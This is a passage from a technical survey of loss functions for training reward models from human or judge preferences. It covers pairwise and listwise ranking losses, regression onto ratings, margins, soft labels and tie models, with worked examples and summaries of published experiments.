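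The reason is that one pass over the pairs trains the network on each answer several times. In a ranking of nine, every answer belongs to eight pairs, so shuffling can put the same text into eight separate updates. Each repetition gives the network another chance to memorise whether that text wins or loses. Keeping the pairs in one batch produces a single update from their combined gradient. In the example, B's two gradients cancel, so B's text contributes nothing to a joint update, whereas separate batches would train the network on it twice.

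Joint batches also take less compute, because the network processes each answer once instead of once per pair. The team divided the summed loss by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine ranked answers counts no more than one with four. A Plackett-Luce loss needs all of a prompt's scores at once, so it keeps the answers together. A fair comparison with the pairwise loss must therefore put all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch.

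### Choosing only the best answer

A rater can also just name the best answer on the list. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four continuations or summaries at a time and trained the reward model with

L = −log( e^(r_b) / Σᵢ e^(rᵢ) )

where r_b is the score of the answer they picked. This is the first factor of Plackett-Luce on its own. The team chose four options to spread the cost of reading the prompt over more answers. They had also tried asking for absolute scores, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently. For continuing text in a given style, 5,000 such choices were enough to train a policy that people preferred to the original model 86% of the time.

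The loss does not depend on the rater's order for the other three answers. It pushes down the highest score among them the most, even if the rater thought that answer was a close second.

### Losses from search ranking

Most of these losses come from research on search engines, which order documents by relevance to a query. RankNet (2005) uses the pairwise logistic loss, and ListMLE (2008) is another name for the Plackett-Luce loss. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies these losses to language models by training a policy on them directly, but the formulas work equally well with a reward model's scores.

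One criticism of RankNet and ListMLE is that they use only the order of the labels, even when the labels are nearly tied. Two other search losses use the labels' values. ListNet (2007) divides the labels by their sum and uses the results as target probabilities for a softmax over the model's scores. The raters' scores of 4, 3 and 1 become targets of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125.

LambdaLoss multiplies each pair's logistic loss by a weight:

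wᵢⱼ = |2^(ψᵢ) − 2^(ψⱼ)| · |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|

Here ψ is an answer's label, scaled between 0 and 1, and τ is its position in the model's current ranking. The weight is large when the labels are far apart and the positions are near the top, where a search user would notice a mistake. With the raters' scores divided by 4, the weights are 0.585 for A over C, 0.169 for A over B and 0.093 for B over C.

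The derivatives of each loss for the example show how much they differ. A negative number means that training raises the score.

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −0.388 | 0 | +0.388 |
| Plackett-Luce | −0.335 | −0.024 | +0.359 |
| Softmax on the best answer | −0.335 | +0.245 | +0.090 |
| ListNet | +0.165 | −0.130 | −0.035 |
| LambdaLoss | −0.115 | +0.021 | +0.095 |

Only ListNet lowers A's score, because the model gives A a probability of 0.665, which is above the target of 0.5. That target depends on where the rating scale starts. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, the same ratings would give a target of 0.455.

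### What the theory says about efficiency

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two uses of a ranking under two strong assumptions: the true reward is a linear function of d known features, and raters follow Plackett-Luce exactly. Both estimators then converge to the true weights. For the split version, the error is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n) with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of rankings. The bound for the full likelihood is worse by a factor of K², which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose proof.

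With enough data, the full likelihood gives more precise estimates than splitting rankings into pairs, because no well-behaved estimator has a smaller asymptotic variance than maximum likelihood when the model is correct. Splitting is not maximum likelihood, since it multiplies the probabilities of dependent pairs as if they were independent. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

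When all the answers are equally good, the variance formulas simplify and the advantage is easy to calculate. A ranking of K answers then gives as much information as 2(K − H) independently judged pairs under the full likelihood, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and as much as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) such pairs when the ranking is split into pairs.

| Answers ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth, Plackett-Luce | Worth, all pairs |
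|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 |

Splitting therefore wastes only about 6% of the data with four answers and 12% with nine. It is also somewhat more robust, because it needs only the pairwise probabilities to be right. Suppose B′ is a near copy of B, and raters rank A above both half the time and below both half the time. The pairwise loss correctly gives all three answers equal scores. Plackett-Luce puts A 0.25 below the others, and a softmax on the best answer alone puts it 0.69 above them. Near copies are common when one policy writes all the answers.

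Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, note that earlier guarantees, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, do not improve as rankings get longer. They study a learner that chooses which answers to have ranked, and prove that its shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly as d/√(KT) after T rankings of K answers. Splitting rankings into pairs achieves the same leading term as Plackett-Luce. It also did better in their synthetic tests, though they attribute this to the algorithm's method of selecting answers, which needs an approximation only under Plackett-Luce. Longer rankings helped in tests on two real question-and-answer datasets, with a reward model in place of human raters.

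Another argument for longer rankings comes from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024), which suggests that modelling three or more answers at once could reduce a model's sensitivity to small changes in near-certain preferences. If A and C each beat B 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 50% chance of beating C. If A instead beats B 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to 91%. Plackett-Luce does not remove this sensitivity from the pairwise probabilities, because they depend on the score gaps in the same way as in Bradley-Terry.

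Zhu and colleagues' other main result is that a converging reward estimate does not guarantee a good policy. The estimate converges only in directions that the data covers, so an answer that rarely appears in the comparisons can keep a score that is far too high. They construct a case with four answers in which always picking the highest-scoring one gives an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, however large the dataset. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to consider all the reward functions compatible with the data and choose the policy whose worst expected reward among them is highest. In the same case, the shortfall then shrinks as 1/√n. Pessimism is still needed when more answers are ranked at once. The exact procedure is impractical for neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty on departures from a reference model as serving a similar purpose.

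### Tests on the same rankings

In the cleanest recent comparison, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They trained one reward model with Plackett-Luce and another on all the pairs from each ranking, with the same ranking sizes and number of queries, and then trained a policy with each reward model. The table gives the policies' mean success rates over five runs, with Plackett-Luce first.

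| Task | 3 images | 4 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% |
| Close a door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% |
| Press a button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% |

Splitting did better in six of the nine comparisons. The largest difference was on the button task with five images, where Plackett-Luce did better (p = 0.045, or 0.405 after correction for the nine tests). The standard errors reach 22 percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected an advantage of the size the theory predicts. The same number of queries about single pairs gave success rates of 89%, 39% and 38%, so the extra comparisons in a ranking brought no clear benefit.

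The results for language models come from training policies directly. Liu, Qin and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and labelled them with a reward model. The pairwise, Plackett-Luce and LambdaLoss losses all gave better results with lists of more than two answers, and LambdaLoss improved most. This is stronger evidence for using the label values, which the other two losses ignore, than for listwise modelling itself. On mathematics problems, *TPO* (2024) found that a softmax loss performed worst of four, behind pairwise logistic, ListMLE and LambdaLoss.

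### The cost of a full ranking

Longer rankings place "a greater burden on annotators" (*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Zhu and colleagues cite advice from psychology to compare no more than seven options at once, which is fewer than some InstructGPT labellers had to rank. The lower places may also be noisier. Raters have little reason to think hard about which of two bad answers is seventh and which is eighth, but the Plackett-Luce loss gives that choice as much weight as the choice of the best answer.

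The usual argument for rankings is that the rater reads the prompt only once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that ranking five answers is faster than labelling all ten pairs, which is probably true. But by the formula above, a ranking of five nearly equal answers gives about as much information as 5.4 independent pairs, so ranking saves time only if it is faster than judging five or six pairs.

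If the lower places are unreliable, a developer can keep only the first few factors of the Plackett-Luce likelihood. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that ranking the top m items cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about m, compared with naming only the winner. The proof assumes that raters choose the lower places as carefully as the first, which is disputed.

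Raters can also build a ranking by comparing two items at a time. The method in *Listwise Reward Estimation* places each new item in an existing list by binary search, which takes about two comparisons per item, and then trains with a pairwise loss. One wrong comparison early in the search can misplace the item relative to many others.

Katkuri and colleagues argue that using language models as raters removes much of the reason to ask about only two answers at a time, because the models do not tire. In their experiments, Plackett-Luce did best with four images on two of the three tasks and with five on the third, so the results do not show that longer rankings are better.

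## Regression onto scores and the case for it

Regression trains the reward model to match each answer's rating, whereas pairwise and listwise losses constrain only the differences between the model's scores. If raters gave an answer a 3, the model should output 3, whatever it outputs for other answers to the same prompt.

### Squared error

The usual regression loss for N rated answers is the mean squared error,

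L = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ)²

where rᵢ is the model's score for answer i and sᵢ is the raters' score. The derivative with respect to rᵢ is 2(rᵢ − sᵢ)/N. It is proportional to the error and reaches zero when the score equals the rating. Beyond that point it changes sign, so a model that scores an answer 6 when raters gave it a 4 has to come back down. The scores therefore can't drift apart without limit, as they can under the pairwise logistic loss.

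In the running example, the model scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the raters gave them 4, 3 and 1. The model ranks the answers in the same order as the raters, but its errors are −2, −2 and −1, so the mean squared error is (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3. The derivatives are −1.33, −1.33 and −0.67, so training raises all three scores, including that of C, which the pairwise loss would lower. Most of the loss comes from the model's scores being too low overall. Adding 1.67 to each would cut the loss from 3 to 0.22, and the remainder comes from the gap between B and C, which is 1 in the model's scores and 2 in the ratings.

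When several people rate the same answer, the best score under squared error is their mean. If the ratings have mean m and variance v, the average loss at score r is

(r − m)² + v

and v does not depend on r. For ratings of 0, 2 and 4, the best score is 2, and a loss of 2.67 remains however long training lasts. The derivative, 2(r − m), depends only on the mean, so training on the average of three ratings has the same effect as training on all three. The pairwise loss, by contrast, needs the individual judgements, because it infers the strength of a preference from the rate of disagreement. Squared error does lose the disagreement itself, and only a model that predicts a distribution of ratings can retain it.

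The same rule applies to answers the model cannot distinguish. If half of a group of similar-looking solutions deserve a 4 and the other half contain a hidden error and deserve a 0, the best prediction for each is 2. A regression model's scores therefore tend to cover a narrower range than the ratings.

Squared error is the maximum likelihood loss if each rating equals the answer's true quality plus Gaussian noise with the same variance for every answer. Real ratings fit this assumption poorly at the ends of the scale, since raters can only err downwards on a perfect answer. The loss also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, though raters may not see them as equal.

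### Other losses for single answers

Because the gradient of the squared error grows with the error, one badly wrong rating can have a large effect. The absolute error, |r − s|, has a gradient of constant size, and the score that minimizes it is the median rating. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold δ and linear beyond it. If four raters give an answer a 4 and a fifth gives it a 0, the score that minimizes the loss is 3.2 under squared error, 4 under absolute error and 3.75 under a Huber loss with δ = 1.

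Some answers are simply right or wrong. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the binary cross-entropy loss is

L = −z log σ(r) − (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r))

and its derivative is σ(r) − z. This is the pairwise logistic loss against an imaginary opponent with a score of 0, whom right answers beat and wrong answers lose to. The opponent supplies the zero point that ordinary comparisons lack, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of being right.

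Verifiers for mathematics are the best-known models trained on such labels. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and labelled each by whether it reached the correct final answer. A verifier learned to predict this label after every token of a solution. At test time the team used it for best-of-n sampling, with 100 new solutions per problem. With a 6-billion-parameter model, this method slightly outperformed a single solution from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

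Cobbe and colleagues used squared error, even though cross-entropy is the usual choice for binary labels, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. This is unsurprising, since both losses are minimized by predicting the probability that a solution is correct. For squared error, the best prediction is the mean label, and the mean of a set of 0s and 1s is the share of 1s. The labels were probably a greater limitation than the loss, because a solution with flawed reasoning could still reach the right answer and be labeled correct.

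Another approach divides the rating scale into bins. For a scale from 0 to 4, the network has five outputs, a softmax turns them into probabilities, and the loss is minus the log of the probability assigned to the raters' choice. The reward is the mean of the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Ordinary cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins, so if the rating is 4, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on 3 or on 0. HL-Gauss corrects this by spreading each label over neighbouring bins in the shape of a bell curve. Two-hot, a simpler method, splits the label between the two nearest bins, so that 3.3 becomes 70% on 3 and 30% on 4.

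The main evidence for bins comes from video games. *Stop Regressing* (2024) tested these losses on value functions, networks that predict the total future reward in a game. Across 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss did substantially better than both squared error and two-hot. When training used a fixed set of recorded games, performance declined during training with squared error but stayed generally stable with HL-Gauss. The benefit may be smaller for reward models, because human ratings are fixed and lie within a narrow range, while the targets of a value function change during training and vary widely in size.

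### Several scores per answer

When raters score several attributes, the final linear layer can have one output for each, and the loss is the sum of their squared errors. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models predict all five scored attributes. A version based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench, and one with 340 billion parameters scored 92.0%. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute part of this performance to the verbosity output. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a model trained on preferences alone can learn to reward length instead of quality. Training it to predict verbosity as well can help it separate the two.

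In HelpSteer2, however, helpfulness hardly correlates with verbosity (0.06) and correlates very strongly with correctness (0.94). Predicting attributes other than helpfulness may therefore add little. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues later trained a model on helpfulness alone, it scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five attributes.

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning need a single number, so developers have to combine the attribute scores. The simplest option is a plain average. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a variant of its model, which also has a pairwise output on the same network. But an average gives verbosity as much weight as correctness. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) instead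 searches in steps of 0.05 for the weights that correctly order the most HelpSteer2 validation pairs. Five attributes with 21 possible weights each give about four million combinations, and there are only 352 pairs to test them on, so the winning weights may partly fit noise.

Fixed weights are also the same for every prompt, although safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra. ArmoRM, the model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe, chooses its weights according to the prompt. The team built it in stages:

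- They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had pairwise training, froze it, and fitted a linear layer by squared error to predict 19 attributes from eight datasets.
- They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute, choosing the multiple so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset.
- They trained a small gating network to read the prompt and output 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected attributes.

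The gating network learned from ten preference datasets with the pairwise logistic loss. The finished ArmoRM model scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench that includes some older test sets at half weight, compared with 83.6 for the pairwise model it started from. It is unclear how much of this 5.4-point gain comes from regression, because ArmoRM also used more data and a second round of pairwise training.

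The final reward is also no longer on the scale of the original ratings, since a learned combination of attribute scores need not keep the meaning that the individual scores have from regression. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, found that ArmoRM's scores for the two answers in a pair typically differed by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 4 to 10 for a Skywork model of the same size.

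### Two early experiments

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared ratings with preferences for machine translation. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a 5-point scale, and 14 compared them in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. A quarter of the items appeared twice, to test whether each rater judged them the same way both times.

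The team trained one reward model on the ratings with squared error and another on the preferences with the pairwise logistic loss. In both cases they added automatically scored translations to limit overfitting. They then used each reward model to train a translation system by reinforcement learning.

| | 5-point ratings | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.231 | 0.239 |
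| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Reward model's correlation with edits needed | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Translation quality after training (BLEU) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Krippendorff's α measures agreement and is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The third row gives the rank correlation between the reward and the amount of editing a translation needs to match a reference, so more negative is better. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations, and the system scored 27.0 before this training.

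Raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing translations than when rating them, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The reward model trained on ratings was nevertheless better, and it led to a slightly better translation system. This result can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the two models were also trained on different labels, one on 800 rated translations and the other on 400 pairs.

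Kreutzer and colleagues also tried labels without human noise, computed from reference translations, and the advantage of squared error was even larger (−0.257 against −0.131). But they obtained the preference probabilities by applying a softmax to the two translations' quality scores. If those scores run from 0 to 1, even a perfect translation is preferred to a useless one with a probability of only 73%, so the pairwise model was learning from an unusually weak signal.

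In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of the loss by training two sets of reward models on the same ratings. The data were 500 news articles with five summaries each, and five crowd workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale. One set of models learned the average ratings by squared error. The other learned from the ten pairs of summaries for each article, where the better summary was the one with the higher rating.

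The pairwise loss gave a higher rank correlation with human ratings than squared error in all six combinations of network and text encoder that Böhm and colleagues designed, by 0.007 to 0.059. With the best combination, the correlations were 0.505 for the pairwise loss and 0.487 for squared error. On ordinary correlation, which also takes the distances between scores into account, squared error did better in two of the six. They attribute this pattern to the pairwise loss training directly for correct order. They used only a pairwise reward model to train summarisation systems, so the experiment does not compare the resulting policies.

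The two studies disagree about which loss works better, but the differences were modest and both used far smaller networks than current reward models. Later matched tests on HelpSteer2 with a 70-billion-parameter model found that the best versions of the two approaches performed almost equally well.

### The case for regression

The main advantage of regression is a scale with a fixed meaning. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that their regression model's scores typically stay within the raters' range of 0 to 4. Their best pairwise model gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.65. A score of 2 is thus middling from the first model and close to the maximum from the second. The pairwise model had even started training from the regression model, so its scores were originally on the 0 to 4 scale, and nothing in the pairwise loss kept them there. (The team also extrapolated the changes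 in its weights beyond the end of training, which may have widened the range further.)

A fixed scale allows filtering by a threshold and comparisons across prompts. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) claims the same benefit for pairwise training because the model scores each image without reference to others. Scoring images separately is not sufficient, however, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the pairwise loss.

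*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer that converts pairwise scores into probabilities. A layer that takes only the score as input can correct the overall scale, but it cannot remove an offset that differs from prompt to prompt. Regression determines these offsets because the labels contain them, provided raters apply the same standard to every prompt.

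Reinforcement learning with GRPO loses this benefit because it subtracts each prompt's mean score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore have practically the same effect on the policy as 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The version in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also divides by the standard deviation.

Regression can also learn from ties. A model trained on two answers that both scored 3 learns that each is mostly helpful and that the gap between them should be zero. Developers usually leave such pairs out of pairwise training. In HelpSteer2, about 27% of pairs have equal helpfulness scores. The regression models could train on about 20,300 rated answers, while the pairwise models could use only two-thirds as many.

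Finally, each rated answer is a training example by itself. This suits products that show a user only one answer, which the user can rate but not compare with another. Such ratings are easy to collect but can be poor. Kreutzer and colleagues point to an online shop that had collected 148,000 five-star ratings for about 70,000 translated product titles. Training on them gave disappointing results, which the researchers blamed on unreliable ratings.

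### Raters who use the scale differently

The standard objection to ratings is that one person's 3 is another person's 4. A common remedy is to standardise the scores of each rater:

z = (s − mean of the rater's scores) / (standard deviation of the rater's scores)

Suppose a harsh rater scores three answers 2, 1 and 0, and a lenient rater scores them 4, 3 and 2. Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives both raters the same scores: 1.22, 0 and −1.22. In the translation experiment, this correction raised agreement between raters from 0.231 to 0.282, above the 0.239 for pairwise preferences, which have no equivalent correction.

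Standardising each rater's scores assumes that all raters saw answers of similar quality. If one rater received better answers than another, standardising removes a real difference in quality. The scores also lose some of their fixed meaning, because a standardised score of 1 means "well above this rater's average" instead of "mostly helpful". These problems are greatest in a project like HelpSteer2, which had many raters, few of whom rated the same answers.

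NVIDIA instead had raters score the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which encouraged them to give a much better answer a much higher score. It also averaged several ratings per answer, whereas the original HelpSteer dataset had only one. Averaging reduces random error and makes the scale finer, since the mean of three ratings on a five-point scale can take 13 values. With the same base model and loss, a reward model trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1% on RewardBench, and one trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, and its answers came from stronger models, so better ratings explain only part of the improvement. Still, the improvement is far larger than any difference the early experiments found between losses.

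Another objection is that a coarse scale hides differences. Many HelpSteer2 pairs have equal scores even though one answer is consistently preferred, and a model trained on those scores learns to treat the two answers as equally good. One solution is a more detailed rubric. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, a language model acting as a judge checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no questions written for the prompt. Ten equally weighted questions allow 11 scores. The additional levels help only if the questions cover what makes one answer better than another.

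### Training on scores from judge models

Judge models now supply many of the labels for reward models because they cost much less than human raters. A developer could also use the judge directly as the reward, but this is slow. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that a judge asked for a score from 1 to 10 writes out its reasoning first, and sometimes returns a score that the training program cannot read. Training a reward model on the judge's scores limits these problems to a single round of labelling.

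The judge may need training to score well. Standard reinforcement learning rewards it only for matching the label exactly, so if the label is 4, a 3 is as bad as a 0. *REAL* (2026) instead uses a regression loss, which penalizes near misses less than large errors. This training improves both the judge's written reasoning and its final score.

Despite the availability of scores, the usual practice is to ask the judge only which of two answers is better, according to Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*. They compared this with two ways of using scores, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 prompts. One was SteerLM, the multi-attribute regression method behind NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models. The other fits the gap between two answers to the difference between the judge's scores:

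L = (Δ − (s_c − s_r))²

where s_c and s_r are the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. This loss uses the distance between the scores but not their level, so it gives up the fixed scale.

| Judge | Benchmark | Pairwise logistic | Attribute regression | Regression on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 70.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | RM-Bench | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.3 |
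| Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 56.7 | 58.0 | 59.5 |

Using scores worked better than the pairwise loss in seven of the eight comparisons, though neither way of using them was always best. The results suggest that a judge's scores contain useful information beyond the order of the answers, at least for a small reward model with little data.

Judge scores can also cluster. If a judge gives 80% of answers an 8, 10% a 7 and 10% a 9, a reward model that outputs 8 for everything has a mean squared error of only 0.2 but cannot rank any answers. Zhou and colleagues try to make scores more informative by giving the judge a reference point. The judge first rewrites a rejected answer, fixing its faults with as few changes as possible. It then scores the new version with the old score in its prompt, so that the difference reflects how much the corrections improved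 the answer. Zhou and colleagues drop pairs whose scores differ too little. Adding the rewritten answers to training with regression on the score gap raised the RewardBench results to 76.8 with GPT-4o as judge and 78.7 with Qwen3-14B, but some of that gain may come from the closely matched answers rather than the scores.

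## Losses that use how strongly one answer is preferred

The plain pairwise loss doesn't account for how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose the raters in the running example judge A slightly better than B, B better than C, and A much better than C. The model scores A one point above B and B one point above C, so the two pairs have the same loss and gradient, even though the raters' preference is stronger in the second pair.

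Grades of preference strength can also reveal the order of two answers that nobody compared directly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann et al.) explains that if A is far better than C but only slightly better than B, then B must be better than C. Without the grades, these two comparisons show only that A is better than both.

A grade also indicates how reliable a label is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Its helpfulness reward model agreed with the raters on 80.7% of held-out helpfulness pairs in the top grade, 67.5% and 60.9% in the next two, and 54.7% in the lowest, little better than guessing. People also agreed with one another more often on the clearer pairs. Different loss formulas can therefore treat a high grade as a large distance between two answers, a reason to give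 the pair more weight, or a high chance that other raters would agree.

### Margins

Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap:

L = −log σ(Δ − m)

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades of preference, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. Meta considered these pairs the most important for improving the chat model. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes.

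The formula moves the whole loss curve m units to the right. A pair whose gap equals its margin has a gradient of −0.5, the same as a pair with no gap under the plain loss. Training therefore keeps widening the gap after it passes m.

The margin mostly affects pairs that the model already orders correctly. When the gap is much larger than the margin, the loss is close to e^m · e^(−Δ), so a margin of 3 multiplies the gradient by nearly 20. On a badly misordered pair, the gradient without a margin is already close to its limit of 1, so the margin adds almost nothing.

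Margins are also in the same units as the scores, whose scale can drift under the pairwise loss. A margin of 3 has a large effect when typical gaps between scores are around 2, but little effect when they are around 20.

Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". That explanation fits the argument that enough binary labels reveal the strength of preferences by themselves, but the paper gives it only in passing and without numbers. It is also not evidence that margins do harm. Meta still made some use of how far apart the answers were by leaving pairs of similar answers out of the training data.

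### Scaled losses and soft labels

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues moved the grade outside the logarithm:

L = −m · log σ(Δ)

Here m is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better, so a "much better" pair has the same effect as if it appeared in the training set three times. This loss doesn't require a particular gap between the two answers' rewards, and it did better than the margin loss in NVIDIA's own tests on HelpSteer2.

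Another option is to turn the grade into a probability p that the chosen answer is better:

L = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* traces this soft-label loss to Apple's foundation models of 2024, and gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for four grades. The soft-label loss equals the expected plain loss when a share p of raters prefers the chosen answer, so the grade is used in place of the vote share, which most datasets don't collect. The derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero when σ(Δ) = p, so the four example values set target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

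The table gives the gradient with respect to the gap for A over C, where raters labelled A "much better". The model's current gap is 2. The other columns show the gradient if the gap were 4, or if the model had C ahead by 2.

| Loss | Δ = −2 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.881 | −0.119 | −0.018 |
| Margin of 3 | −0.993 | −0.731 | −0.269 |
| Scaled by 3 | −2.642 | −0.358 | −0.054 |
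| Soft label of 0.95 | −0.831 | −0.069 | +0.032 |

The margin loss has the largest gradient at the current gap between the two answers' scores. When the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, the scaled loss has a gradient nearly three times as large as any of the others. Only the soft-label loss can reduce a gap that has grown too large, so it is the only one of the four that sets a finite gap when every label agrees.

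The choice of loss can change which answer scores higher. Suppose two raters call A slightly better than C and a third calls C much better than A. The plain loss weights the three labels equally and is minimised when A's reward is 0.69 above C's. If the scaled loss gives the third label a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, C leads by 0.41. With soft labels of 0.75 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one, A leads by only 0.07. With margins of 1 and 3, A leads by 1.03, more than under the plain loss, because the gradient from the third rater's label cannot exceed 1 however large its margin.

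Each loss thus depends on its own assumption about grades. The scaled loss assumes that one "much better" is worth three times as much as one "slightly better". The soft label assumes that 95% of people would side with a rater who says "much better". But nearly everyone can agree on a slight preference, as with the two essays that differ by one spelling mistake. The margin loss doesn't correspond to any model of a rater who must pick one answer, since its probabilities for the two choices, σ(Δ − m) and σ(−Δ − m), add up to less than 1. If raters can also call two answers equal, the missing probability can be interpreted as the probability of a tie.

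### Ties

When raters consider two answers equally good, a soft label of 0.5 pulls the gap between their rewards towards zero, whereas a margin or a weight does not help. Statisticians have treated ties as a separate outcome since the 1960s, and two of their models are still in use.

In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a rater declares a winner only if one answer seems better by more than a threshold, log k:

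P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log k), P(C wins) = σ(−Δ − log k)

The rest of the probability goes to a tie. The loss for a decisive pair is therefore exactly the margin loss with m = log k, and the tie accounts for the missing probability. Davidson's model of 1970 instead keeps the odds between winning and losing at e^Δ, as in Bradley-Terry, and adds a tie with a weight ν:

P(tie) = ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

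With k = 5 and ν = 4, both models give two equally good answers a two-thirds chance of tying, but they differ once there is a gap. At Δ = 2, Rao and Kupper's model gives A a 60% chance of winning, a tie 38% and C 3%. Davidson's gives A 38%, a tie 56% and C 5%. Ties between unequal answers are much more likely under Davidson's model, so a tie is weaker evidence that the gap should be zero.

*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Rao and Kupper's form with k = 5 to train a reward model that scores generated videos. For most of the newly labelled pairs, five annotators scored each video from 1 to 3 on three criteria, and a pair counted as a tie if the weighted totals differed by at most one point. The version with ties was more accurate than the plain loss on all four benchmark measures, by 0.35 to 3.47 points. Ties were plentiful and clearly defined because the training labels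 came partly from ratings, whereas HelpSteer2's zero labels mostly record disagreement.

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extend the idea to any number of grades. They represent a graded comparison as a number s, which could run from −1 (C much better) to 1 (A much better), and give it the probability

P(s) ∝ f(s) · e^(sΔ)

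where f is the distribution of grades that raters would give to two equally good answers. With three grades this is Davidson's model, and with two it is Bradley-Terry, apart from a factor of 2 in the scale of the scores.

The derivative of the loss is the expected grade minus the observed grade. With seven evenly spaced grades and the same f for all of them, a gap of 2 gives an expected grade of 0.67, which is almost equal to "better" (2/3). A pair labelled "better" would therefore barely change the scores, and one labelled "much better" would have a gradient of −0.33.

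Fageot and colleagues prove that with a Gaussian prior on the scores, this loss has a single minimum, and that if the grades are bounded, one stray comparison can move the scores only a limited amount. The proofs assume that each item has its own separate score, as on Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos on a 21-point scale. They do not carry over to a neural network, where the loss is not convex in the parameters. The method also needs a number for every grade, so someone has to decide, for example, whether "better" is twice as far from zero as "slightly better".

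### Learned cut points

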